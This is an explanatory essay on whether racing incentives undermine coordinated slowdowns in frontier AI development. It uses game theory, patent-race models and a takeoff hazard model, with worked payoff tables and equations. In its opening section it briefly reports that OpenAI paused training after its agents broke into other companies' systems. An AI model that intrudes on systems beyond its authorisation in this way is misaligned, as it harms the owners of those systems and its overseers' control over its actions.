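# Whether Racing Incentives Make Coordinated Slow AI Development Stable

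## What it means for a slowdown to hold

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *Racing* means developing capabilities as fast as possible, whatever the risk. A *slowdown* means keeping development below full speed so that safety work can keep up. People in the industry often call this pacing, and a pause is a slowdown to zero speed. Whether a slowdown would last is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists have used game theory to study races for patents and inventions since about 1980, and some applied it to AI in 2026.

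At Davos in January 2026, the heads of two AI labs said they would like to go slower. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered (quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In another session that week, he said that a slightly slower pace might be good but "would require some coordination". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he wished for five to ten years instead of the one or two he expected. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and that a deal binding both sides to go slower would be very hard to enforce, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. If the United States stopped selling those adversaries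 chips, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that they could work it out.

In July employees of the leading labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and soon more than 1,200. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a point Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He also reproduces a rough count that puts the signatories at about 4 per cent of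 the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Development continued anyway. When releases slipped, the government was mostly the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks and that officials' findings forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. OpenAI did pause its own model training in July, after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, but that was one company reacting to its own accident. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from the Davos remarks and ask why slowing down together is hard if everyone would rather do it.

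### The terms

A *player* is anyone whose choice affects the result, such as a lab or a government. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan for what to do in every situation it might face, such as "stay slow until a rival speeds up, then race". A *payoff* is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. If a lab would rather share a safe market than fight over a dangerous one, its payoff is higher for sharing the safe market.

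An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Two racing labs are in equilibrium if neither would do better by slowing alone, even if both would be better off slowing together. A slowdown is *stable* if no party gains by speeding up, given how the others would respond.

That last clause brings in threats, and some threats are empty. A lab might threaten to wreck both companies' data centres if its rival cheats. But once the rival has cheated, carrying out the threat would only make the lab worse off, so the rival can ignore it. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* doesn't rely on empty threats, because at every point the game could reach, each player still does best by following its plan, given the other players' plans. The threat "If you race, I will race too" is credible whenever racing against a rival that races is better for a lab than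 staying slow.

The *discount rate* measures how much less a player values a payoff for arriving later. At 10 per cent a year, $110 next year is worth $100 today. A *hazard* is the rate per unit of time at which an event occurs if it has not occurred yet. With a hazard of 2 per cent a year, the chance that the event does not occur within ten years is about 82 per cent.

A lab's discount rate and the hazard rate of a disaster add together, so the same hazard takes a larger share of value from a more patient lab. A steady income of $1 million a year, discounted at 10 per cent, is worth $10 million now. A 2 per cent annual hazard of a disaster that ends the income for good raises the effective rate to 12 per cent and lowers the value to $8.3 million, a loss of 17 per cent. A lab that discounts at 30 per cent loses only 6 per cent of its value to the same hazard, so it has much less reason to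 give up speed for safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same tendency in a full model of two competing firms, where a lower discount rate makes pacing easier to sustain.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose labs A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to slow or to race. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists A's first.

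| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Promises don't help, because A gains 2 by racing if it believes B's promise to slow, but only 1 if it expects B to race.

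*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces such a temptation to two forces. First, a lab with a head start improves its own chance of winning at the other labs' expense, without making the industry's total prize any bigger. Second, each of N labs bears only 1/N of the extra danger its own speed creates.

Now cut the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2 and leave everything else alone.

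| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A does better by slowing too, since it gets 3 rather than 2. If B races, A still does better by racing. This is an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt, and it now has two equilibria in which each lab makes a definite choice, one with both labs slow and one with both racing. A's best choice therefore depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B slowing. Slowing gives A an average of 3*p*, and racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. Slowing is worthwhile if 3*p* is at least 1 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least one half.

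The threshold of one half rises if the lone-racer payoff is higher or if A has more than one rival. With a lone-racer payoff of 2.8 instead of 2, the game is still an assurance game, but A must be 83 per cent sure that B will slow before slowing makes sense. If the payoff stays at 2 but A has four rivals, any one of which can spoil the slowdown by racing, A needs about 84 per cent confidence in each, assuming it treats their choices as independent.

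The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 2 on any lab that races would be enough, because each lab would then do better by slowing, whether its rival slows or races. Better information would not help two labs that play only once, though it can help if they play repeatedly. In the assurance game, the labs need only good enough reason to expect each other to slow down, so no penalty is necessary.

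Suppose instead that A moves first and B sees what A does. In the assurance game, B answers a slowdown with a slowdown because 3 beats 2. A foresees this and slows, so both get 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, B answers a slowdown by racing because 5 beats 3. A foresees this and races. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, contains a much richer version of this argument. It proves that when each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped, no subgame-perfect equilibrium carries the technology past the point where the danger of going further outweighs the profit even for a firm whose rival stands still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop as well.

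*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a corresponding distinction between two tools of international agreements. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans at every kind of mental work.) Verification lets each side check whether the other is complying. Enforcement adds penalties for breaking the agreement. Verification alone can be enough to sustain cooperation in an assurance game, but a one-off prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement.

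### Which game the labs are in

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* both describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In the Transformer article, each executive would prefer to slow down but none will do it alone, which fits the assurance game equally well. In both games' tables, the labs prefer 3 each to 1 each, and a lab that slows against a racing rival gets 0. The tables differ only in the payoff to a lab that races while its rival holds back, and nobody at Davos asked Hassabis or Amodei what they would do in that position, if they were sure that everyone else had slowed and could speed up unnoticed.

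Amodei's remarks seem to describe both games. He thought an enforceable agreement was necessary with rivals abroad, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma, but he expected to work things out with Hassabis, which suggests an assurance game. The comments under the July letter divide in a similar way. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it, is a remedy for an assurance game.

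*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that in 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms build-ups both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt, in which a state prefers restraint if it expects the same from others.

The risk of catastrophe makes an all-out race much less attractive, but that alone does not remove the incentive to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. They first lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers. Racing still has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Then they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could really dominate everyone else, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.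 With these numbers, that is only barely true. Racing and slowing now have the same payoff against a slow rival, and racing has the higher payoff against a racing rival, so slowing makes sense only for a player who is certain that the rival will slow too. Their argument therefore depends largely on their further proposals, such as enforcement, which would push the payoff for racing alone below 3.

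A prisoner's dilemma between labs becomes an assurance game if the danger also threatens a lab that races alone. It does in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where the risk depends on how far the leading firm has gone and a disaster ends both firms' profits. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does when the risk is low compared with the profit from going further. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms resume after a pause and assumes that safety knowledge improves with time. Of the racing and pacing strategies it studies, only racing is an equilibrium at low hazard, only pacing is at high hazard, and both are in between. In that middle range, one pair of firms could race while an identical pair paces, because they expect different things of their rivals.

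### Desirable, wanted, stable

Much of the public argument about a slowdown conflates three questions: whether it would be good, whether the parties want it, and whether it would hold.

A pact among incumbents could be stable and still be bad for the public. The tables cannot show whether a slowdown would be good, since they contain only the labs' payoffs and leave out everyone else who would gain from AI or suffer from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also count only firms' profits, but they note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about the losses to society. They mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the incumbents and their profits.

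The parties want a slowdown if they do better when all slow than when all race, as they do when those payoffs are 3 and 1. But not every game has this ordering. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, in each round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get only 1 each. Game theorists call this ordering *Deadlock*, and an agreement to play safe would leave both players worse off. The experiment adds a risk that builds up with unsafe play, and once its maximum passes about 13 per cent, two safe players do better over the whole game, although unsafe play remains the tempting choice in every round. So whether the parties want a slowdown can depend on how large they think the danger is and how far ahead they look.

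Whether a slowdown would hold depends on how the payoff for keeping to it, 3, compares with the payoff for breaking it while others keep to it, which is 5 or 2 depending on the game. The Davos remarks and the July letter are decent evidence that many people in the labs would want a slowdown. The companies' endorsements count for more here than the signatures do, because employees do not set a company's pace. But the remarks and the letter are poor evidence that a slowdown would hold, because in a prisoner's dilemma it collapses even though everyone sincerely wants it.

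To tell whether a particular slowdown would hold, we first need to replace the models' invented numbers with real ones, which come from answering five questions. We then need to check whether people in actual races behave as the models predict. We can judge a given pledge or rule only after both steps.

1. How do labs make progress? If it comes from steady accumulation, a brief burst of speed gains little, but if it comes in sudden breakthroughs, a brief burst might decide the race.
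2. How much does it pay to arrive first? This fixes most of the gap between the lone racer's 5 and the 0 of the lab left behind.
3. What would a disaster that hits every racer cost, and how much of that cost would fall on the lab that caused it?
4. What do rivals know of each other's progress? A lab that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has to guess what speeding up would gain it.
5. How soon would the others notice a breach, and what would they then do? Until they respond, the cheat collects 5 a round. Afterwards it gets 1.

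## Describing how progress is made in a race

A lab that breaks a slowdown for three months gets three months of extra work done. If that work doesn't bring success at once, it may still leave the lab ahead, or it may give no lasting advantage. Economists have modelled both cases. In a *memoryless* race, a firm's chance of success depends only on its current effort, so a firm that has searched for ten years is no closer to the discovery than one that started today. In other races, past work counts, so a firm can be ahead or behind. Whether a slowdown would hold depends heavily on which kind of race the labs are in.

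### Races without memory

The early patent-race models are memoryless. A firm in such a race is like someone who buys lottery tickets every day, in that buying more tickets improves the chance of winning that day, but past losing tickets don't help. The main models appear in Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Dasgupta and Stiglitz's *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), and Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), which reworks Loury's model.

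Lee and Wilde's version can be solved by hand when there are two firms. Firm 1 chooses a hazard *x*₁, its rate of success per year, and firm 2 chooses *x*₂. A hazard of *x* costs *x*²/2 a year, so each equal increase in the hazard costs more than the last. The first firm to succeed wins a prize worth 1, and the other gets nothing. Both firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year.

Let *V*₁ be the value to firm 1 of its place in the race. At a 10 per cent discount rate, that place has to bring in 0.1*V*₁ a year to be worth *V*₁. At rate *x*₁ the firm wins, which gains it 1 − *V*₁, because it gets the prize and gives up its place. At rate *x*₂ the rival wins and firm 1 loses *V*₁. All the while it pays *x*₁²/2. So

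0.1*V*₁ = *x*₁(1 − *V*₁) − *x*₂*V*₁ − *x*₁²/2,

which rearranges to

*V*₁ = (*x*₁ − *x*₁²/2) / (0.1 + *x*₁ + *x*₂).

Firm 1 raises its speed until the extra cost per unit of hazard, *x*₁, equals the extra gain, 1 − *V*₁, so its best speed is *x*₁ = 1 − *V*₁. The same holds for firm 2, and in equilibrium both choose the same speed *x*. Substituting *V* = 1 − *x* into the formula gives 1.5*x*² − 0.9*x* − 0.1 = 0. The positive solution is about 0.70, and each firm's place is then worth about 0.304.

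If the two firms choose their speeds together, a success by either one gains the pair only 1 − 2*V*, because both firms give up their places. Setting *x* = 1 − 2*V* leads to *x*² + 0.1*x* − 0.1 = 0, so the best joint speed is about 0.27 each, and each place is worth 0.365. Racing shortens the expected time to discovery from 22 months to less than 9 and lowers each firm's value by a sixth. The whole difference arises because a racing firm ignores the loss its success causes its rival.

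If each firm can only choose between these two speeds, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B goes at 0.27 | B goes at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| A goes at 0.27 | 0.365, 0.365 | 0.219, 0.426 |
| A goes at 0.70 | 0.426, 0.219 | 0.304, 0.304 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and more rivals make it worse. With five firms, each races at a speed of 0.89, while the best joint speed falls to 0.18.

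That last result depends on how firms pay for research. In Loury's model a firm commits its whole budget at the start, and an extra rival makes each firm spend less, although the industry spends more in total. In Lee and Wilde's model a firm pays as it goes and stops when somebody wins. Reinganum (1982) explained why the results differ in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*. An extra rival lowers a firm's chance of winning in both models, but in Lee and Wilde's it also shortens the time the firm expects to keep paying. AI labs do some of each, since the money spent on a finished data centre is sunk but spending on electricity and salaries stops when the project does.

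Reinganum also let firms plan their effort over time, up to a date at which they would give up. Firms accumulate knowledge in this model, but each new piece is equally likely to bring success, so a firm's best plan depends on the date and not on who knows more. Effort rises as the final date approaches because a place in the race is worth less when little time remains, so a firm gains more by winning. With two firms and a perfect patent, effort rises by half between a distant start and the deadline, on top of the growth that comes from discounting. Labs that expected a law to close the race on a known date would have a similar reason to speed up as that date approached.

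In the basic memoryless race without a deadline, every lab is equally tempted to break a slowdown at every moment, and no lab can have a lead that would make the slowdown more stable. But a breach is also worth little unless it lasts a long time. Suppose B races permanently once it notices that A has sped up. In the worked example, cheating gives A more than the 0.365 it gets from the slowdown only if B takes nearly eight months to notice. If A's extra work hasn't succeeded by then, it leaves A no closer to success.

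### When a small lead settles the race

In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a contest without memory isn't really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. In their first model, a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research, so research loses money at first and becomes profitable later. A firm is either in the race or out of it, and can't return once it leaves. A single firm would make a profit, but two firms would each make a loss if both stayed to the end.

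Suppose firm 1 starts one day before firm 2. If both keep going, firm 1 will be the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile even against a rival that never quits. Nothing can drive it out after that, and firm 2, a day behind, would lose money by continuing. Firm 2 can work this out on the first day, so it drops out immediately. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small quantity. Because discovery is random, firm 2 could have won by luck if it had stayed in, but it could never have become the favourite.

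The result depends on the assumption that two firms can't both profit by racing to the end. If they could, neither would leave, however far behind it was.

Their third model is more useful for judging a breach, because a firm learns what its rival did in each period only when that period is over. A firm needs a fixed number of steps to finish. In each period it can rest, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. If two firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, or each has an even chance if they have gone equally far.

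Suppose two firms are each four steps from a prize of 20, and a single step costs 1 while a double step costs 3. If both take single steps, each pays 4 for an even chance of the prize, an expected gain of 6. If both take double steps, each pays 6 and the expected gain falls to 4. Now suppose A takes a double step in the first period while B takes a single one. A has two steps left and B has three, so A can finish in the next period whatever B does. A is sure to gain at least 20 − 6 = 14, and B loses the 1 it spent. The threat that B will race once it notices the breach doesn't deter A, because by then B can't catch up.

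In this model, a firm that is two or more steps behind always drops out, and the leader goes back to advancing one step at a time. Close rivals compete hard, and firms that start level research intensively until one pulls ahead. On average, this burst of research uses up the whole profit that the eventual monopolist makes. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) reached a similar conclusion for races without luck. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition can change its behaviour only in the first stage.

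So a large lead slows this kind of race. But the leader then settles at the speed that is best for itself, which needn't be safe. In the worked example of a memoryless race, a firm with no rival would choose a speed of 0.36, about half the speed it would choose against one competitor.

### When the follower can catch up

Preemption fails if a firm that is behind can jump ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with a two-stage race, where a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can start on the final one. The less experienced firm may get lucky and make the preliminary invention first, and its rival may then quit. The hope of such a *leapfrog* can keep a follower in a race it would otherwise leave.

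Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added chance to their own model. They found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage version of Lee and Wilde's race, where each stage ends with a random breakthrough that the rival sees at once.

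Their equations also use the worked example's prize of 1, discount rate of 10 per cent and cost of half the hazard squared. The table compares the equilibrium speeds with the speeds that would maximise the two firms' total value.

| Position | Racing | Best joint speed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has made the first breakthrough | 0.35 each | 0.21 each |
| One has made it | leader 0.47, follower 0.25 | leader 0.35, follower 0.08 |
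| Both have made it | 0.70 each | 0.27 each |

A slowdown requires the largest cut in speed when the firms are level and near the end of the race. At that point, the speed that is best for each firm individually is more than two and a half times the speed that is best for them jointly. This ratio is about 1.7 at the start and only 1.3 for a firm in the lead.

The joint plan nearly stops the follower's work, since most of it repeats what the leader has already done. The follower's position is worth 0.049 under that plan and 0.055 if both firms race. So the follower wouldn't want the slowdown in the first place, unless the leader paid it to join or the plan let it go faster. The leader could afford to pay because the plan raises the value of its own position from 0.53 to 0.60.

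A slowdown can also hold for a while and then fail. Grossman and Shapiro give an example in which two firms can each go slowly for free or pay to go faster. Both would be better off going slowly throughout, but in the only equilibrium they go slowly until one makes the first breakthrough, and then both speed up. An observer of the first phase might mistake it for stable restraint.

Sharing results can also intensify a race. If the leader licenses its breakthrough to the follower, the follower doesn't have to repeat the work, but the two start the final stage level and both work harder than before. In some of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, with high fixed costs or a small prize, even joint research in the first stage lowered the firms' combined profits for this reason. A pause that let a second lab catch up with the first could make the slowdown harder to maintain afterwards.

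*An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) shows that the follower, rather than the leader, can be the one who works harder. It models a firm's hazard as the sum of two parts, one from its current effort and one from its stock of knowledge, which can fade with time. A firm with a large stock can ease off because its past work still gives it chances to win. When the hazard rises in proportion to knowledge, the follower always works harder than the leader, and the gap between them shrinks. The two firms' total effort is then highest when they are far apart, the reverse of the pattern Harris and Vickers found.

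A follower that tends to catch up can still lose most races. In one of Doraszelski's examples, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock of knowledge at which both firms would eventually settle, and the follower starts with none. The follower wins 14 per cent of the races that end very early and about 28 per cent of all races.

This result weakens if knowledge brings increasing returns. When the hazard rises with the square of knowledge, the follower works harder than the leader at every point of the race in only 13 per cent of the parameter settings that Doraszelski tried. In many of the others, the follower holds back until it has built up enough knowledge. Doraszelski also expects the advantage to move back towards the leader if past work multiplies the effect of current effort instead of adding to it. The few industry studies that the article reviews mostly found followers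 trying to catch up.

### Which race the AI labs are in

AI development is clearly not memoryless. A lab builds each generation of models on the code, data and experience of the last one, and it keeps them if it pauses. Fudenberg and Koh likewise model a firm's capability as the sum of its past speeds in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A memoryless model fits one part of the work, the search for a single new idea that could occur to anyone. But even the first lab to find such an idea needs a stock of chips and know-how to use it.

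The race also has stages, one for each generation of AI models. A training run can go better or worse than expected, so a lab that is behind on one generation may lead on the next, as in race models with leapfrogging. Grossman and Shapiro assume that rivals see each breakthrough at once, which fits AI less well because a lab can use a model internally before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh study a fixed delay before rivals see a breakthrough and find that a longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

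I would expect fewer labs to drop out than the preemption models predict.

Preemption occurs only when a race can't support two firms and they earn nothing before the finish. AI labs sell each generation of their models, and no patent shuts out the lab that arrives second. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also earn profits throughout the race, and these rise with a firm's own capability and fall with its rival's. Under these conditions, a lab can fall well behind and still have good reason to continue.

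A lab that stops training can keep installing chips, which complicates the effect of a pause. Suppose that a lab's capacity doubles every year and that its progress depends on all the computation it has ever done. If it pauses for the first year while its rival carries on, it will be only ten weeks behind the rival in total computation by the end of the third year. But the same growth makes a late breach more tempting, because a month of secret training at the end of a one-year pause uses twice as much computation as a month at the beginning.

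Labs also use AI to speed up AI research, so past progress multiplies current effort, as in the variant that Doraszelski expected to favour the leader. The leader's head start, measured in time, need not grow. Two identical labs that follow the same path two months apart stay two months apart, but more progress fits into those two months as research speeds up. A short breach therefore matters more if the prize depends on the gap in capability.

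The best description is probably a staged race in which progress accumulates and followers can catch up. In such a race, a slowdown is under the most strain when labs are close together and believe that a decisive stage is near. The effect of a large lead is less clear from the models because it depends on how much past progress makes new work more productive, and Doraszelski's results change with that assumption.

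The classic models all leave out a disaster that would harm the losers as well as the winner. The loser of a patent race gets nothing, however recklessly the winner worked, and a firm that drops out has no further stake, whereas an AI lab that dropped out would still be exposed to the danger its rivals created. The firms in the worked race slow down to save money, so 0.27 is their most profitable joint speed and doesn't take safety into account. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, development has no direct cost, and danger is the firms' only reason to slow down. The classic models can therefore show who gains from a burst of speed, and when, but not how much speed is too dangerous.

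### How the wrong model misleads

Suppose two labs agree to slow down and inspectors check them every three months. Under the memoryless model, the agreement looks sound. In the worked example, a lab that cheats for three months and then faces a full race gets 0.333, less than the 0.365 it gets by complying. In the step race, with three months as the period, the same inspections do not deter cheating. A lab that cheats gets at least 14 instead of 6, and the inspectors arrive after the race is effectively over. Neither set of numbers describes real labs, but the inspections and the promised response are the same in both cases, and only the assumption about past work differs.

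The opposite mistake is to rely too much on preemption. A government might help one lab build a large lead, hoping that the others would give up and the leader could then be careful. This works in the step race, at least in the sense that the leader slows down. In Doraszelski's race with proportional returns, the leader also slows down, but the followers work harder than it does and close part of the gap. If the leader had counted on using its lead for a long period of safety work, the lead would shrink while that work was still under way.

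## Measuring how much the prize depends on arriving first

In the worked example, two firms race for a *winner-take-all* prize, so the first to succeed gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Few markets are that extreme, and the second lab to build a powerful model can usually still sell it. A lab hurries because winning pays more than losing, so leaving something for the loser weakens the reason to race, sometimes too much.

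### When the loser keeps a share

Suppose the winner gets a share *w* of the prize and the loser gets 1 − *w*. The discount rate is still 10 per cent, and a hazard of *x* still costs *x*²/2 a year. Firm 1's place in the race is now worth *V*₁, where

0.1*V*₁ = *x*₁(*w* − *V*₁) + *x*₂(1 − *w* − *V*₁) − *x*₁²/2.

When firm 2 succeeds, firm 1 gives up its place but collects the loser's share. Firm 1 raises its speed until the extra cost, *x*₁, equals what it gains by winning, *w* − *V*₁. In equilibrium both firms go at the same speed *x*, so *V* = *w* − *x*. Putting this into the equation gives

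1.5*x*² + (1.1 − 2*w*)*x* − 0.1*w* = 0.

With *w* = 1, this is the equation of the original race. The table gives the solution for four values of *w*.

| Winner's share | Speed of each firm | Expected months to discovery | Value of each place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 9 | 0.304 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 13 | 0.349 |
| 0.635 | 0.27 | 22 | 0.365 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 39 | 0.348 |

With an even split, a firm gets 0.5 whoever succeeds first. Its own research only makes success come sooner, and its rival's research does the same without using any of the firm's resources. Each firm therefore relies on the other's work, and both go at little more than half the speed that would be best for them jointly. They end up about as well off as they would be if the winner took 80 per cent of the prize.

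A racing firm chooses *x* = *w* − *V*, and the joint plan requires *x* = 1 − 2*V*. Racing firms therefore choose the best joint speed when the winner's share, *w*, is 1 − *V*. The loser then gets *V*, which is what its place was worth just before its rival succeeded. Since the loser loses nothing when its rival succeeds, a racing firm no longer ignores any harm to the other firm when it chooses its speed. *V* is 0.365 under the joint plan, so the winner's share must be 0.635, or about 0.64. At that share, neither firm gains by going faster than 0.27, and the slowdown holds without inspections or penalties.

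In *Noncooperative Oligopoly and Preemptive Innovation without Winner-Take-All*, Stewart (1983) found the same pattern for firms searching for a valuable resource deposit. Exactly one division of the profits makes rivals search at the rate a cartel would choose, and that division always gives the losers a share.

But the winner's right share depends on how many firms are racing. With five firms in the worked example, the winner should keep about 34 per cent of the prize and each loser should get about 16 per cent. If five firms used the two-firm share of 63.5 per cent, each would race at a speed of 0.49, although their best joint speed is 0.18.

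*On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races* (Denicolò and Franzoni, 2010) is mainly about the danger of sharing the prize too much. It argues that letting later inventors into the market can turn a race into a "waiting game", and it prefers winner-take-all in many circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries. But its goal is to get useful inventions, so it treats slow research as a failure. The joint optimum of 0.27 also leaves out any danger from speed. If speed is itself dangerous, 0.15 might be closer to the right speed.

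### Putting a price on a head start

In a real market, how much a lab gains by arriving first depends on whether customers, investors and staff stay with it when a rival catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, represents this with a *logit contest*, in which each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by the same factor, *e*^κ, where κ is the *contest sensitivity*.

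Gan uses a κ of 0.075 a month. At that value, a one-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.08, and a one-year head start by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level. When κ is zero, the winner is random and speed doesn't help, and as κ grows, the contest approaches winner-take-all.

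A lab's chance of arriving first depends only on the gaps between the labs' arrival dates. If a binding slowdown delays every lab by a year, each has the same chance of winning as before. A lab that slows down alone reduces its chance with every month of delay.

### The value of a month of delay

Gan applies this contest to a *takeoff*, the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab puts all of them out of business.

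The hazard rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and it falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. Delay therefore lowers risk by letting a lab reach each level of capability knowing more about safety, but raises it by keeping the lab at each dangerous level for longer. If nobody learned anything about safety during the delay, it would only lengthen the exposure, and even labs acting together would have no reason to slow down.

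The *cumulative hazard* is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan defines the *value of a month* as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers this total. A value of 8.3 per cent means a reduction of 0.083, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent. In the main calibration, the value of a month is high when labs go fast and falls as they slow down. Labs stop slowing when it falls below the *hurdle*, Gan's term for what they lose by delaying another month.

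In the first case, one rule binds all three labs. Another month of delay doesn't change their odds of arriving first, so the only downside is that everyone's payoff comes later. Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, so the hurdle for another month of delay is 0.25 per cent.

A lab deciding for itself faces a much higher hurdle:

1. By arriving a month earlier, it gains 0.25 per cent from discounting, as before.
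2. It also improves its chance of the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. In Gan's calibration, a winner ends up with four times as much as a loser, so the better odds raise the lab's expected payoff by 2.5 per cent. Its total gain from a month's speed is 2.75 per cent.
3. If the lab delays alone, cumulative hazard falls by only a third of what it would if all three labs delayed. The other two labs share that benefit, but the lab doesn't count their share. The value of a month must therefore be three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent, before the lab accepts the delay.

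For *N* labs with a monthly discount rate *r*, the formula is

hurdle = *r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain at the end, which Gan sets at one half. The first term is discounting. The second is the *hazard externality*, the part of the danger from one lab's speed that falls on the others. The third is the contest. With three labs they come to 0.25, 0.50 and 7.5 per cent a month. If speed had no effect on who won the prize, the hurdle would be only 0.75 per cent.

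| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research (%) | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| One rule for all | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The last row describes something close to a pause. Labs that spend 0.06 per cent of their computing power on capability research still finish within six years, because Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, its best result would be a 30-month takeoff and a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

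### How much of the race the contest explains

Moving from the race to a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, or 91 per cent of that 69-point gap. But if the hazard externality is removed first, the chance falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent of the gap.

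The order in which the two forces are removed matters because their effects multiply. Each lab counts a third of the hazard it could remove, which triples the effect of every private reason to hurry, including the contest. Removing either force therefore makes the other's effect much smaller, so quoting the 91 per cent alone as the contest's contribution would be misleading.

The numbers also depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18-month takeoff, the three labs and the 75 per cent risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the size of the prize, the discount rate, the growth of computing power and the labs' 50 per cent research share. Gan chose κ, the contest sensitivity, so that three racing labs would settle on that share, rather than estimating it from market data. The resulting value, 0.075, is the sensitivity that would explain such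 a race if the other assumptions were right.

This inference depends heavily on the assumed danger. With a 25 per cent risk at full speed, a racing lab's hurdle is only 1.7 per cent a month, which leaves much less to attribute to the contest. The same calculation then implies that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.12, compared with 2.5 in the main case. The contest's average contribution to the gap falls to 44 per cent. If the risk were below about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed.

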